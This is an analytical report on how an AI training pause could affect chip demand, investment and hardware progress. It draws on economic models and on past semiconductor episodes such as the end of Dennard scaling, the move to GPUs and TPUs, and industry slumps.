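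A run 25 times as large would make a model less than 25 times as capable. In the relation that Gundlach and colleagues use, the part of a model's loss that more computation can remove is proportional to computation^(−0.155). Using 25 times as much computation would reduce that part by about 39%, and using twice as much would reduce it by 10%. These figures cover only pretraining, and a small reduction in loss can still bring large new capabilities.

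Without a pause, the same trends would have produced a run 25 times as large after two years, so a pause would not make the largest run bigger than it would have been otherwise. The worry is that runs would grow suddenly when the pause ended, but two practical obstacles would slow that growth. Laboratories usually test methods at intermediate sizes before they pay for a much larger run. Clusters built for inference would also need more links before they could train a single model. A government could slow the growth further by raising the limit in steps.

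### Would chip demand fall?

The most disputed premise of the overhang argument is that companies would keep buying chips. Critics expect chipmakers to plan for lower demand once their largest customers no longer need ever larger clusters. Chipmakers would then add less capacity and spend less on research, so the supply of computing power would grow more slowly. The critics note that chips ran short even when nobody was restricting training. Manufacturers that were too cautious to meet demand in a boom would probably be more cautious in a pause. The critics also doubt that laboratories would keep raising their budgets through a pause of, say, ten years.

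Defenders reply that the largest training runs are only one source of demand. Use of existing models would keep growing, and Nvidia sold graphics chips to video-game players long before AI laboratories wanted them. They attribute the shortages instead to the years it takes to build factories, even when owners are eager to expand, and to Nvidia's market power, since a company with such power can profit from supplying less than buyers want.

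Nvidia earned only about 7% of its revenue outside data centres in its latest quarter, far too little to pay for its current research and production, so the argument from video games has become much weaker. The argument from inference is now stronger because demand for tokens recently grew about tenfold in a year. Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments also make it hard to argue that chipmakers are still planning cautiously.

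The length of the pause may explain much of the disagreement. During a two-year pause, most new chips would come from existing factories and from designs already in development, and buyers have signed contracts for many of them. A laboratory's computing power could well grow threefold or more in that time. Over ten years, chipmakers would replace nearly all of those designs and many of the factories, and their decisions would depend on how much they expected to sell under the rule. The overhang argument therefore depends most on how much chip spending would grow during a pause. Order books and contracts could give a reasonable estimate for a short pause, but no comparable evidence exists for a long one.

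### Investment in the GATE model

In GATE, the growth of computing power depends on how an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware, and research into better hardware and software. The planner chooses the mix that maximizes the value of people's consumption over time. Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of work, and the amount of inference determines how many "digital workers" do it. The planner invests part of the extra output in more AI.

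In the model, hardware improves faster when the planner spends more on research:

yearly improvement = θ × (current efficiency)^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ.

The constant θ sets the overall pace. If φ is positive, each improvement is harder than the last, so research spending has to keep rising to maintain the pace. Assuming λ is 0.5, a pause that halved research spending and changed nothing else would slow hardware improvement from 40% a year to about 27%, and the two-year factor would drop from 2.0 to 1.6. The slowdown would be delayed, because the next generation of chips is already in development.

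In GATE, rapid purchases are also disproportionately expensive because factories and suppliers cannot expand overnight. With one set of invented values in the cost formula, a buyer that has 100 units of computing power pays about 390 to add 100 units a year for two years, but about 870 to add all 200 at once. Companies that expected a pause to end soon would therefore have a reason to keep buying steadily instead of competing for chips when everyone else resumed buying.

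*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the model's best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. The figure is this high because workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, so AI that could do all their work would justify huge spending in advance.

Users of GATE can impose a cap on large training runs, but Epoch AI's headline results assume no cap. The closest published comparison is a test of investor uncertainty. Potlogea and Ho assumed a 50% chance that AI would never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, and that investors would capture little of the benefit of research. Under these assumptions, investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. The research assumption had little effect on its own, so most of the fall came from uncertainty. Investors who saw a 50% chance of a permanent cap might also cut back,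 because the cap could leave AI unable to do much of the work they were counting on.

GATE's production equation also suggests how much inference could earn under a permanent cap. In the default settings, tasks complement each other, so more digital workers help less and less if people still have to do the remaining tasks. If a cap held AI at a share f of all tasks, even unlimited inference could raise the economy's effective labour by a factor of at most

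(1 − f)^(−2.54),

assuming that workers move freely to the tasks AI cannot do. At 10% of tasks, the limit is about 1.3, and at 30% it is about 2.5. Demand for inference would therefore stop growing eventually. But a 30% increase in the world's effective labour would be worth trillions of dollars a year, so the limit could be far above today's spending on chips. Better algorithms would also raise it over time.

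These results are better evidence of the direction of a change in investment than of its size. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain why the recommended investment is so much higher than what investors spend, and they consider one of the model's default predictions, 23% world growth in 2027, extremely unlikely. The planner has no competitors and the model does not calculate prices, so it cannot show Nvidia cutting its prices to keep customers. Epoch AI warns in its *GATE* (2025) announcement against treating the outputs as precise predictions, and adds in its user guide that odd results may come from errors in the program's search for the best plan.

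The most important unknown in GATE for studying training caps is how the share of tasks AI can do depends on the size of the largest training run. A cap would reduce investment only slightly if today's models could already do many more tasks with better tools and more inference, but it would remove most of the return that justifies the spending if each new group of tasks needed a much larger run.

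### Pauses in which computing keeps growing

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes the opposite assumption about investment, that computing power doubles every six months whatever the rule. The paper follows one laboratory from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work, a period that would take 18 months at full speed. The laboratory divides its computing between customers, safety research and research to make models more capable.

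A 12-month pause at the start of this period delays its end by only 5.2 months, because the laboratory's computing power quadruples during the pause. In the model, research speed is proportional to the square root of the computing power used, so the laboratory resumes at twice its earlier speed.

Gan's equations also show what would happen if a pause slowed chip purchases. The table below assumes that growth returns to a doubling every six months as soon as the pause ends.

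| Computing power after a 12-month pause, relative to the start | Delay in reaching the final milestone |
|---|---|
| 4 times (Gan's assumption) | 5.2 months |
| 2 times | 8.4 months |
| Unchanged | 12 months |
| 0.7 times (no purchases, 30% depreciation) | 14.1 months |

A pause that stopped the growth of computing power would delay the final milestone more than twice as long as one that let that growth continue. Chip buyers' reactions would affect how much time a pause gained, as well as who lost money.

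Gan's assumption of fixed growth in computing is hardest to believe under the paper's strictest policy. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then resumes development and gives all its spare computing to safety. It serves no customers for 30 months, yet its computing power grows 32-fold. Somebody would have to pay for those chips while the laboratory earned nothing from them. Gan lists this assumption among the paper's limitations, but notes that it could also understate growth, because a laboratory limited to a certain share of its chips for research might buy more to restore its speed.

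The paper also questions the view that an overhang makes a pause more dangerous. In its main scenario, AI development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project for illustration. A 12-month pause at the start reduces that chance by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. The early models are the least dangerous, so waiting adds little risk, and the extra computing power then lets the laboratory spend less time with the most dangerous models before the period ends. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk. The result assumes that moving through each stage faster does not make it more dangerous overall, an assumption that those who worry about an overhang reject.

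Gan mainly asks whether a regulator can promise both low monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. No rule can guarantee both unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as in the main scenario, and Gan's strictest policy requires 69%. Gan therefore treats the productivity of safety research as the most important quantity to measure. Forecasts of chip investment depend more on how quickly computing power would grow under the rule.

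Chip purchases could also affect how long a pause lasted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes two rival countries that agree to stop making their AI models more capable while their computing power keeps growing. At the start, the country that is six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. That falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two, so inspectors would have less time to catch a violation. Under Gan's assumed costs and benefits, the agreement stays worthwhile for both countries until about month 19, or month 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

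If investors expected an agreement to weaken in this way, they would have another reason to keep buying chips, and their purchases would help weaken it. If purchases collapsed instead, a secret project would gain less from waiting, the agreement could last longer, and investors would have less reason to start buying again.

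## What past slowdowns in chip scaling did to investment

For decades, chipmakers improved computers mainly by shrinking transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's arithmetic. In the mid-2000s, shrinking transistors no longer let chips run at higher clock speeds without using more power, and in the 2010s further shrinking became slower and much more expensive. In response, some firms and customers spent their money on different chips, some waited longer between purchases, and some abandoned projects that had already cost a great deal.

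### Dennard scaling and Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Dennard scaling, which the engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues described in 1974, explains why all those transistors did not overheat the chip. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) sets out the rule. In each generation, engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and the voltage, by a factor κ of about 1.4. Three things follow:

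- κ² as many transistors fit on each square millimetre.
- Each one can switch κ times as often.
- Each switch uses 1/κ³ as much energy, because energy depends on capacitance (which falls by κ) times the square of the voltage (which falls by κ²).

The heat from each square millimetre therefore stays the same:

κ² × κ × 1/κ³ = 1.

A new generation gave designers twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, for the same power.

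The rule fails if the voltage cannot fall. By 2004, the thinnest parts of a transistor were only five or six layers of atoms thick and leaked current even when switched off, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004). Lower voltages would have made the leakage worse. With the voltage fixed, the energy per switch falls only by κ, and the heat per square millimetre becomes

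κ² × κ × 1/κ = κ² ≈ 2.

Each generation would then produce twice as much heat at full speed. Designers could allow little extra heat, because air can cool a processor only up to about 130 watts. They had also worsened the problem by raising clock speeds faster than Dennard's rule allowed.

Processor performance grew by 52% a year from 1985 to 2005, a tenfold gain every five and a half years. Afterwards it grew by 22% a year, so a tenfold gain took nearly 12 years.

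### From faster cores to more cores

In May 2004, Intel cancelled its next desktop and server chips, Tejas and Jayhawk, which it had planned to release in 2005. It moved their engineers to dual-core chips, which put two processors on one piece of silicon (eWeek, 2004). That October, *Intel stops the clock race* (Silicon Semiconductor, 2004) reported that Intel had also dropped a 4 GHz Pentium. Intel's fastest processor at the time ran at 3.6 GHz.

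Two slower cores can do more work than one fast core for the same power. Power is roughly proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage. If a designer lowers both by 20%, a core uses about 51% (0.8³) of its original power. Two of these cores use about as much power as the original and do up to 1.6 times the work, if programmers can divide the work between them.

Intel's spokesman told IT World Canada that engineering difficulties had not caused the cancellation and that dual-core chips made more business sense. That business case is hard to separate from the power problem, since heat was the main reason dual-core chips had become the better business. Intel acknowledged the same month that it had hit a "thermal wall".

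Intel cancelled two products, including Tejas, but kept spending. It brought its dual-core designs forward by 12 to 18 months, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*. The first desktop versions went on sale in May 2005. Customers who would have bought a Tejas could buy a dual-core Pentium from Intel instead, much as Nvidia's customers could buy LPUs during a training pause.

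### GPUs and the TPU

Other buyers moved to GPUs, which Nvidia and its rivals had designed to draw images for video games, a task that requires doing the same simple calculation for many points at once. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) compares Nvidia's P100 GPU with an Intel server processor of the same period. The GPU ran at about a third of the clock speed, but it could do 3,584 calculations in parallel to the Intel chip's 28, and its memory was almost ten times as fast.

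By 2007, nearly every computer had a GPU, but few programmers could use one for anything except graphics. That year, Nvidia released CUDA, a set of tools for writing general programs for its GPUs. Researchers then moved simulations of molecules, plasma and seismic waves to GPUs. By Nvidia's figures, the simulations ran 5 to 34 times as fast as on ordinary processors.

In 2012, a program called AlexNet won an important image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the best entry a year earlier. AlexNet used deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, and its developers trained it on GPUs. Every winner over the next several years also used deep learning and trained on GPUs.

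In 2013, Google calculated that it would have to double its data centre capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It designed a chip, the TPU, instead, at a fixed cost that experts put in the tens of millions of dollars. The first TPU, in service from 2015, could run trained models but not train them. Google estimated the chip's advantage at about seven years of Moore's law, or roughly elevenfold if performance doubles every two years.

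### When a specialised chip pays

Thompson and Spanuth argue that these changes had a common economic cause. While general-purpose processors improved quickly, their sales paid for further improvements, which attracted more buyers. Specialised chips soon lost their lead. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) notes that the few attempts to build specialised research supercomputers in that period were financially unsustainable and short-lived. When general-purpose progress slowed, a specialised chip kept its lead for longer, and its design cost became easier to recover. Each buyer who switched to specialised chips then reduced the revenue available to improve general-purpose ones, which slowed their progress further.

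Their model compares one specialised chip with the series of general-purpose chips that the same money would buy. General-purpose chips improve by a fraction λ each year, and the buyer replaces them every four years. The specialised chip costs $50 to make plus a share of a $30 million design cost. A general-purpose chip costs $50 to make plus $50 for design, because its maker sells far more of them. If N is the number of specialised chips, the money spent on one would pay for general-purpose chips for

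T = 2 × (1 + 30,000,000 / (50 × N)) years.

The specialised chip pays if its speed advantage is at least as large as the average speed of the improving general-purpose chips over that time:

speed-up needed = ((1 + λ)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + λ)).

For a production run of 167,000 chips, T is 9.2 years. From 2000 to 2004, the performance per dollar of general-purpose processors rose by 48% a year. At that rate, the specialised chip would have to be about ten times as fast to be worthwhile. It would need to be only 1.5 times as fast at the 8% annual improvement seen from 2008 to 2013.

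Thompson and Spanuth also ask the reverse question of how many chips a designer has to sell. The years in the table come from their formula.

| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed at 48% a year | Years of use assumed | Chips needed at 8% a year | Years of use assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 16 | 15,000 | 82 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 9 | 27,000 | 46 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 3 | 81,000 | 17 |

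No data centre would keep a chip for 46 years, so the model overstates how far the break-even volume fell. It is more realistic to assume that the specialised chip lasts eight years and that the buyer runs several general-purpose chips side by side, replacing them once after four years. If general-purpose chips improve by 48% a year, the replacements are 4.8 times as fast as the first set, and the average speed over the eight years is 2.9 times the starting speed. A specialised chip with a tenfold advantage then does the work of 10 / 2.9 = 3.4 general-purpose chips and their replacements, which together cost about $690. Subtracting $50 for manufacturing leaves $640 per chip to cover design, so the designer has to sell about 47,000 chips. At 8% a year, the same calculation gives about 18,000. The slowdown therefore still reduces the necessary volume, but by a factor of 2.6 instead of 6.

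Switching chips also adds the cost of rewriting software. At $11 a line, rewriting a program of 100,000 lines costs about $1 million, and one as large as Microsoft Office would cost about $500 million. Once a firm has switched, the same expense discourages it from switching back. If a long pause led laboratories to rewrite their software for inference accelerators, some of their chip spending might never return to GPUs.

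The best evidence for the argument from outside AI comes from supercomputers and phones. Until 2010, only a handful of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers had specialised processors. The share of new entries that had them then rose by about three percentage points a year, and in 2018, for the first time, specialised processors added more performance than general-purpose ones. In iPhones, the general-purpose processor had come to take up less than 20% of the chip's area, because specialised circuits use less battery power.

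Thompson and Spanuth also give an example from outside computing. In the 1910s, an American company sold a "home motor" for $11.50 that could power several household appliances. Motors improved too slowly for one design to suit both a small fan and a blender, so manufacturers eventually put a different motor in each appliance. A single case from another industry is weak evidence, but it fits their claim that slow progress favours specialised designs.

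### How much was due to deep learning?

Slower chip scaling alone did not create a large market for accelerators. Deep learning also favoured them, so the best period for isolating the effect of slower scaling is between the end of Dennard scaling, around 2005, and AlexNet in 2012. Buyers began switching to accelerators in those years, mostly for scientific work, but not in large numbers. Two specialised designs also failed after scaling slowed. IBM, Sony and Toshiba's Cell processor, which went into the PlayStation 3 in 2006, was hard to program, and its makers discontinued the line three years later. ClearSpeed, which made highly parallel chips, had to shrink because it sold too few.

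Deep learning would probably have moved to GPUs even if ordinary processors had kept improving quickly. Nvidia measured GPUs as at least 35 times faster. A general-purpose processor improving 48% a year would have needed nine years to close that gap, and GPUs were improving too. Video-game players had already paid for much of the design, so AI researchers did not need to buy hundreds of thousands of chips to make the switch worthwhile.

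The TPU might also have paid off under fast scaling, since the alternative was to double Google's data-centre capacity. Slower scaling made the investment safer. An ordinary processor that improves by 48% a year erases a tenfold lead in six years, while one that improves by 8% a year takes 30.

Deep learning accounted for roughly half to two-thirds of the growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2015 and 2017, assuming its share of sales didn't fall. Thompson and Spanuth report that this revenue more than quadrupled over the period and that about half of it came from deep learning. If revenue rose from 1 to 4, deep learning brought in 2 of the final 4. It therefore added 2 of the 3 if it started from nothing, or 1.5 if its share was already half. The figure of half comes from a 2016 source, before the end of the period, so the true contribution could be larger.

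The causes also reinforced each other. GPUs made AlexNet possible, and its success persuaded companies to pay for better GPUs and TPUs. Slower scaling probably explains much of the gradual shift before 2012 and the spread of specialised circuits in phones. Deep learning better explains the size of the market since then. This suggests that during a pause, better economics for inference accelerators would not move large amounts of spending to them unless customers also wanted much more inference.

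### Longer waits between purchases

Many buyers responded to slower progress by keeping their old machines longer. In 2016, Intel's chief executive said that people were replacing PCs every five to six years instead of every four. American smartphone owners waited 23 months to replace their phones in 2014 and 31 months in 2018.

These delays permanently reduced yearly sales. If a fixed number of people replace their PCs every five and a half years instead of every four, manufacturers sell 27% fewer each year. The longer wait between smartphone purchases implies a 26% fall. Slower progress was probably not the only reason for the delays, since people had also begun using phones for some tasks they once did on PCs, and phones had become more expensive.

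AI companies could make the same choice. If a pause slowed the improvement of accelerators, a cloud company might replace its chips every six years instead of every four. It would still replace every chip, but its annual replacement purchases would be a third lower while the longer cycle lasted.

Intel also slowed its own investment. *Arch2030* (2016) describes its move from two major chip designs per generation of manufacturing technology to three. Intel lengthened the time between generations from two years to three and the accounting life of its equipment from four years to five. In Thompson and Spanuth's illustration of the saving, a company that spends $20 billion a year on research and factories to introduce a new generation every three years would have to spend about $40 billion a year to introduce one every 18 months.

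### Fewer firms at the leading edge

Shrinking transistors was also becoming too expensive for most manufacturers. The cost of building a leading-edge factory and developing its production process rose by about 13% a year, while the semiconductor market grew by 5%. At those rates, costs more than triple in ten years while sales grow by 63%, so the investment takes up about twice the share of revenue.

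Most chipmakers stopped trying to make the most advanced chips of the day. In 2002–03, 25 manufacturers could make them. By 2014–16, only Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries could. Thompson and Spanuth think it very plausible that rising costs drove the others out. Those that remained could cover the higher costs by taking over their former rivals' customers.

GlobalFoundries stopped pursuing leading-edge chips in August 2018, when it halted development of its 7-nanometre process. It had planned to start limited production that year and had installed at least one extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, ASML's most advanced tool, at its factory in New York State. IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development* attributes the decision to a shortage of customers. Fewer chip designers could afford the new generation, and many preferred to get more use out of designs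 for older ones.

GlobalFoundries put its 7-nanometre programme "on hold indefinitely" and moved its researchers to improving 12- and 14-nanometre chips for radios, cars and other products (GlobalFoundries, 2018). It also planned to cut 900 jobs, according to Eurofound. AMD, once its largest processor customer, kept buying older chips from GlobalFoundries but concentrated its 7-nanometre orders at TSMC, according to AMD's statement on SemiWiki. GlobalFoundries' cancelled investment thus increased TSMC's sales.

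Intel's difficulties had a similar effect. It delayed its 10-nanometre process, roughly equivalent to its rivals' 7-nanometre ones, until 2019, five years after its previous generation. TSMC overtook it in 2018, and AMD could plan a server processor for 2019 on a more advanced process than Intel's for the first time this century. Because Intel makes most of its own chips, manufacturing orders moved to TSMC mostly indirectly, as computer makers and cloud companies bought more of their processors from AMD. An accelerator vendor that postponed its next generation during a pause would also risk losing customers to competitors.

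Some researchers expected the slowdown to reduce total investment. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) predicted that manufacturers would replace equipment less often and drastically cut spending on new processes. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that, if the trends continued, the market would support only one leading-edge manufacturer by some time between 2026 and 2032. They thought manufacturers would instead have to introduce new generations much more slowly. The 2021 version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* still reported experts' doubts that much further shrinking would be worthwhile.

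The investment went ahead. The same article cites a forecast that 5-nanometre chips would be in large-scale production by 2026, but TSMC reached that point in 2020. TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, about nine times the cost of a new leading-edge factory in 2017. The forecasts had underestimated demand for AI chips, and sales of those chips now fund much of this spending. Slower scaling concentrated investment in fewer companies without reducing the total.

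### The abandoned move to 450-millimetre wafers

Chipmakers had long cut the cost of chips by moving to larger wafers, and began using 200-millimetre wafers in 1991 and 300-millimetre ones in 2001. In May 2008, Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to aim for 450-millimetre wafers from 2012 (*Intel, Samsung, TSMC Reach Agreement for 450mm Wafer Manufacturing Transition* (2008)). A 450-millimetre wafer has (450 / 300)² = 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one, so chips would become cheaper if processing each wafer cost less than 2.25 times as much.

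In July 2012, Intel committed €829 million to ASML's research on 450-millimetre wafer tools and extreme-ultraviolet lithography, and agreed to buy ASML shares. Of the research money, €553 million was for the larger wafers, according to Evertiq's *Intel buys into ASML* (2012). By then the schedule for the larger wafers had slipped. *What Happened To 450mm?*, by LaPedus, Sperling and Derbyshire, gives the later plan as pilot lines by 2016 and high-volume factories by 2018.

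TSMC withdrew first. Shang-Yi Chiang, its research chief at the time, explained the decision in an oral history that SemiWiki describes. In 2013, he told TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, that the project would occupy too many of the company's researchers. Larger wafers had once helped TSMC against smaller competitors, but its remaining rivals, Intel and Samsung, were bigger and could better afford the change. TSMC announced a shift in priorities towards "advanced technology" to avoid seeming negative about the future. This is one participant's account, given almost a decade later.

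Intel pulled back from 450-millimetre wafers in 2014, reportedly because its factories were underused and it had an empty factory building. ASML stopped developing machines for the larger wafers until it was clear when customers would want the machines. Its spokesperson said the programme was "paused and not killed" (Silicon Semiconductor's *WWK*). The companies' joint research consortium closed at the end of 2016. *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017) quotes an analyst who thought the idea was dead for another five to ten years. Chipmakers still use 300-millimetre wafers.

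ASML and GlobalFoundries both described their decisions as pauses, and neither has resumed the work. If chipmakers postponed new factories during a training pause, they could likewise end up never building them.

### Packaging and stacked memory

As transistors became more expensive to shrink, companies looked for ways to get more from them at the same size. One was to join several pieces of silicon in one package, side by side or stacked. IEEE Spectrum reports that in 2018 the US defence research agency DARPA had a $1.5 billion programme whose partners were using three-dimensional designs to keep improving chips from older factories.

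High-bandwidth memory is the most important result for AI. Nvidia's first GPU to use it, the P100, could move 732 GB per second, and a B300 moves about 11 times as much. Smaller transistors helped, but much of the gain came from placing more and faster memory stacks beside the processor.

Here too, slower scaling was only one cause, because companies that run large AI models would have wanted HBM in any case.

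### Substitution, delay and cancellation in these cases

The same event often falls into different categories for different firms. GlobalFoundries cancelled an investment, while AMD merely changed suppliers.

| Episode | Main response | Where the money or work went |
|---|---|---|
| Intel drops Tejas and Jayhawk, 2004 | Substitution | Dual-core chips from Intel |
| Scientists and AI developers adopt GPUs, from 2007 | Substitution | Nvidia |
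| Google designs the TPU, from 2013 | Substitution | Custom chips instead of more general-purpose servers |
| Consumers keep PCs and phones longer, 2010s | Delay | Fewer sales each year |
| Intel lengthens its production cycle, 2010s | Delay | Longer use of existing factories and equipment |
| Intel's 10-nanometre process slips to 2019 | Delay by Intel, substitution by buyers | AMD and, through it, TSMC |
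| GlobalFoundries stops 7-nanometre work, 2018 | Cancellation by GlobalFoundries, substitution by AMD | TSMC for AMD's orders, older processes for GlobalFoundries' researchers |
| Chipmakers abandon 450-millimetre wafers, 2013–16 | Cancellation after several delays | Other manufacturing research |

Substitution is the most common response on the list, though the list probably overstates how common it is. Successful new chips get more attention than purchases that were never made, and nobody recorded the researchers who gave up a calculation because faster processors did not arrive.

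The responses also varied widely in speed. Intel reassigned its engineers at once, because it already had dual-core designs. Google needed about two years to put the TPU into service, and the change in supercomputers took most of a decade. During a one-year pause, buyers could switch only to accelerators that were already on sale or close to it.

### Limits on suppliers and limits on buyers

When scaling slowed, physics and cost limited what chipmakers could offer, but their customers still wanted more computing for every purpose and were free to use whatever they could buy. A firm that found another route to faster computing, such as a GPU, could sell it to the same customers for the same work. Under a training pause, chips would be as good as before, but the law would forbid one of their uses. A company that invented a better training chip could not sell it for runs above the limit. Demand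 would have to come from other work instead, chiefly inference, so less spending would probably survive than the history suggests.

The analogy is closer for a cap on hardware, because buyers would want more performance from each permitted chip, much as users did when general-purpose processors stopped improving quickly.

A pause could also have an effect like a scaling slowdown if lower sales reduced research on GPUs. Specialised inference chips would then keep any advantage over GPUs for longer. In the earlier example from GATE, halving research spending slowed hardware improvement from 40% a year to 27%. At the slower rate, an inference chip with twice a GPU's performance per dollar would stay ahead for about 35 months instead of 25. That would make custom designs more attractive under a long-lasting rule.

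A pause also differs from a physical limit in that a government can announce its end date in advance. Chipmakers in 2005 had no assurance that transistors would stop leaking current within a year, so they had no reason to keep a single-core design ready. Intel's quick decision to drop Tejas is therefore better evidence of how companies would respond to a permanent cap than to a short pause, during which a laboratory might keep its training cluster intact.

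The closest precedent is GlobalFoundries, which stopped developing 7-nanometre chips because it had too few customers for them. It could probably have made the chips, and it had already installed one of the most expensive machines in the industry. Leading-edge production continued because TSMC found enough buyers, and AI companies have since become some of the most important. If a pause reduced their orders, TSMC would have to find other customers for its most advanced factories.

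## What happened when demand for chips collapsed or a use was stopped

A training pause would reduce demand for chips, and falls in demand have been common in the chip industry. In three slumps since 2000, chipmakers cut spending on factories much more than on research, and sales passed their old peak within about four years. Rules that ended one use of a machine have been rarer. When such rules took effect, owners moved the machines to another country or put them to another use if that earned enough, and otherwise switched them off or sold them.

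### Three semiconductor slumps

Worldwide chip sales fell 32% in 2001, from $205 billion to $139 billion, as the dot-com boom ended. They passed the old record in 2004, at $213 billion (Semiconductor Digest). Chipmakers' purchases of factory equipment fell 41% in 2001, from $47.7 billion to $28.1 billion (Semiconductor Digest, 2002). Those purchases did not pass their 2000 peak until 2017, according to *2017* (2018), from SEMI, the trade association for companies that supply chip factories.

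A recovery time of 17 years overstates the damage, because 2000 was an exceptional year. Equipment purchases nearly doubled that year, from $25 billion in 1999. A speaker in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) considered much of the increase to be excess investment, mostly by foundries. Even in 2001, purchases were 12% higher than in 1999. They fell most in Taiwan, home to the largest foundries, where they dropped 65%. A pause in the next year or two would also follow a boom, so part of any drop in equipment orders might have happened anyway.

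The slump of 2008–09 was milder for chip sales but worse for toolmakers. Chip sales fell 11%, from $255.6 billion in 2007 (AFP, *First drop in semiconductor sales since 2001*, 2009) to $226.3 billion in 2009 (Semiconductor Industry Association, *Global Chip Sales Decline In 2009*, 2010). Equipment purchases fell 31% in 2008 (Silicon Semiconductor, *31% slide for equipment*) and another 46% in 2009 (Evertiq, *Sales of semiconductor manufacturing equipment declined 46% in 2009*, 2010), a combined drop of 63%.

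Spending then returned faster than forecasters expected, and most of the missing purchases turned out to have been delayed rather than cancelled. In 2009, Gartner predicted that purchases of wafer-processing equipment would grow by 38% the next year, according to *Worldwide semiconductor industry capital spending will decline by 47.9 percent*. Purchases actually grew by 149%, as SEMI (2011) reported, and chip sales set a record.

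The 2023 fall in chip sales was concentrated in memory. Memory sales dropped about 29%, to $92.3 billion, while sales of all chips fell 8.2%, to $526.8 billion, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 8.2% in 2023; Market Rebounds Late in Year* (2024). The association's *2025 Factbook* (2025) shows that memory sales rose 79% in 2024, well past their 2022 level.

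| Slump | Fall in chip sales | Fall in equipment purchases | Fall in research spending | Chip sales pass old peak | Equipment purchases pass old peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 32% | 41% | 10%, then 1% in 2002 | 2004 | 2017 |
| 2008–09 | 11% | 63% | 10% in 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
| 2023 | 8% (memory about 29%) | 1% | None at Micron | 2024 | 2024 |

The research spending figures for the first two slumps come from IC Insights' *Semiconductor R&D Spending to Rise 9% After Hitting Record in 2021* (2022). Between the 1980s and 2021, the industry's research spending fell in only four years, by at most 10%. Chipmakers avoid cutting research budgets because a company that stops designing chips has nothing new to sell when customers return.

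If a training pause led to a similar cut in research, chip improvement would barely slow. In GATE's equation for hardware research, with the values used earlier, a 10% cut reduces yearly improvement from 40% to about 38%. But managers in 2001 and 2009 expected demand to recover. Managers facing a permanent cap would have less reason to protect research on training chips.

### How memory makers cut back

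The memory makers responded differently to the same slump. SK hynix (2022) announced in October 2022 that it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Han's *Samsung Semiconductor Escapes 'Deficit Crisis'* reported that Samsung, the largest of the three, planned to keep investment at the previous year's level and refused to cut production artificially. But Samsung announced production cuts in April 2023. Its business in DRAM, or ordinary working memory, was profitable again by the end of 2023, according to Samsung (2024).

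Micron's *Form 8-K* (2023) gives the most detailed account of one company's cuts. In the financial year to August 2023, its revenue fell 49%, from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion, and it sold its products for less than they cost to make. It cut capital expenditure by 36%, from $12.1 billion to $7.7 billion, but kept research spending at $3.1 billion. It wrote down its unsold inventory by $1.8 billion. Its operations brought in only $1.6 billion of cash, so it borrowed $6.7 billion. A chipmaker could borrow like this during a pause only if lenders expected demand to return.

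Besides cutting equipment purchases, Micron reduced the number of wafers it started by almost 30% and moved some idle machines to its newest production processes, according to its *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023). Because these processes need more steps per wafer, the move permanently reduced the number of wafers Micron could make, and the company warned that restoring that capacity would take a long time. Meanwhile, it substantially raised its planned spending on HBM, following data-centre operators, which were moving money from ordinary servers to AI servers.

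Toolmakers' total sales barely fell during the memory slump because other customers replaced the lost orders. SEMI (2024) reports that equipment sales fell only 1.3% in 2023, while sales in China rose 29% to $36.6 billion. Outside China, sales fell by about 12%. Other customers could also replace orders lost to a pause if governments or carmakers wanted new factories at the time.

In 2023, however, growing demand from AI helped chipmakers through a slump in other markets, whereas a training pause would reduce demand from AI itself. Kumar (2025), in *AI helped save the chip industry*, argues that customers outside AI do not want to pay for ever more expensive chips, and that much of the technology in AI processors has little value for other purposes. Kumar was considering a failure of AI itself, when progress seemed to be slowing, but it has not slowed. The argument about other customers still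 holds, but during a pause inference would still need the technology in AI processors.

### Why factory spending falls further than sales

Companies buy equipment partly to replace what wears out or becomes obsolete and partly to grow. Suppose chipmakers have a capacity of 100 units, lose 10 a year, and expect demand to grow by 10. They order 20 units of new capacity. If demand stays flat, they need only 10, so orders halve although sales have not fallen. If demand drops by 5, they need only 5, and orders fall by 75%.

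The same arithmetic applies to AI chips, and the effect is larger because computing capacity is growing fast. At the growth rate Epoch AI expects for 2026, 100 units of computing power would become 300 in a year. If 30% of the old capacity depreciated, buyers would need 230 new units. If a pause held total demand at 100, they would need only 30, or 87% fewer, even though every installed chip stayed in use. If growth in inference still doubled total demand to 200, they would need 130, or 43% fewer.

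Both falls are larger than the 26% in the high case of the earlier exposure estimate, which assumed that spending on everything except the forbidden runs would continue as planned. Falls this large would happen only if a pause also slowed the growth of inference, for example because customers stopped expecting better models. Chip orders therefore depend more on how fast permitted uses grow than on whether installed chips stay busy.

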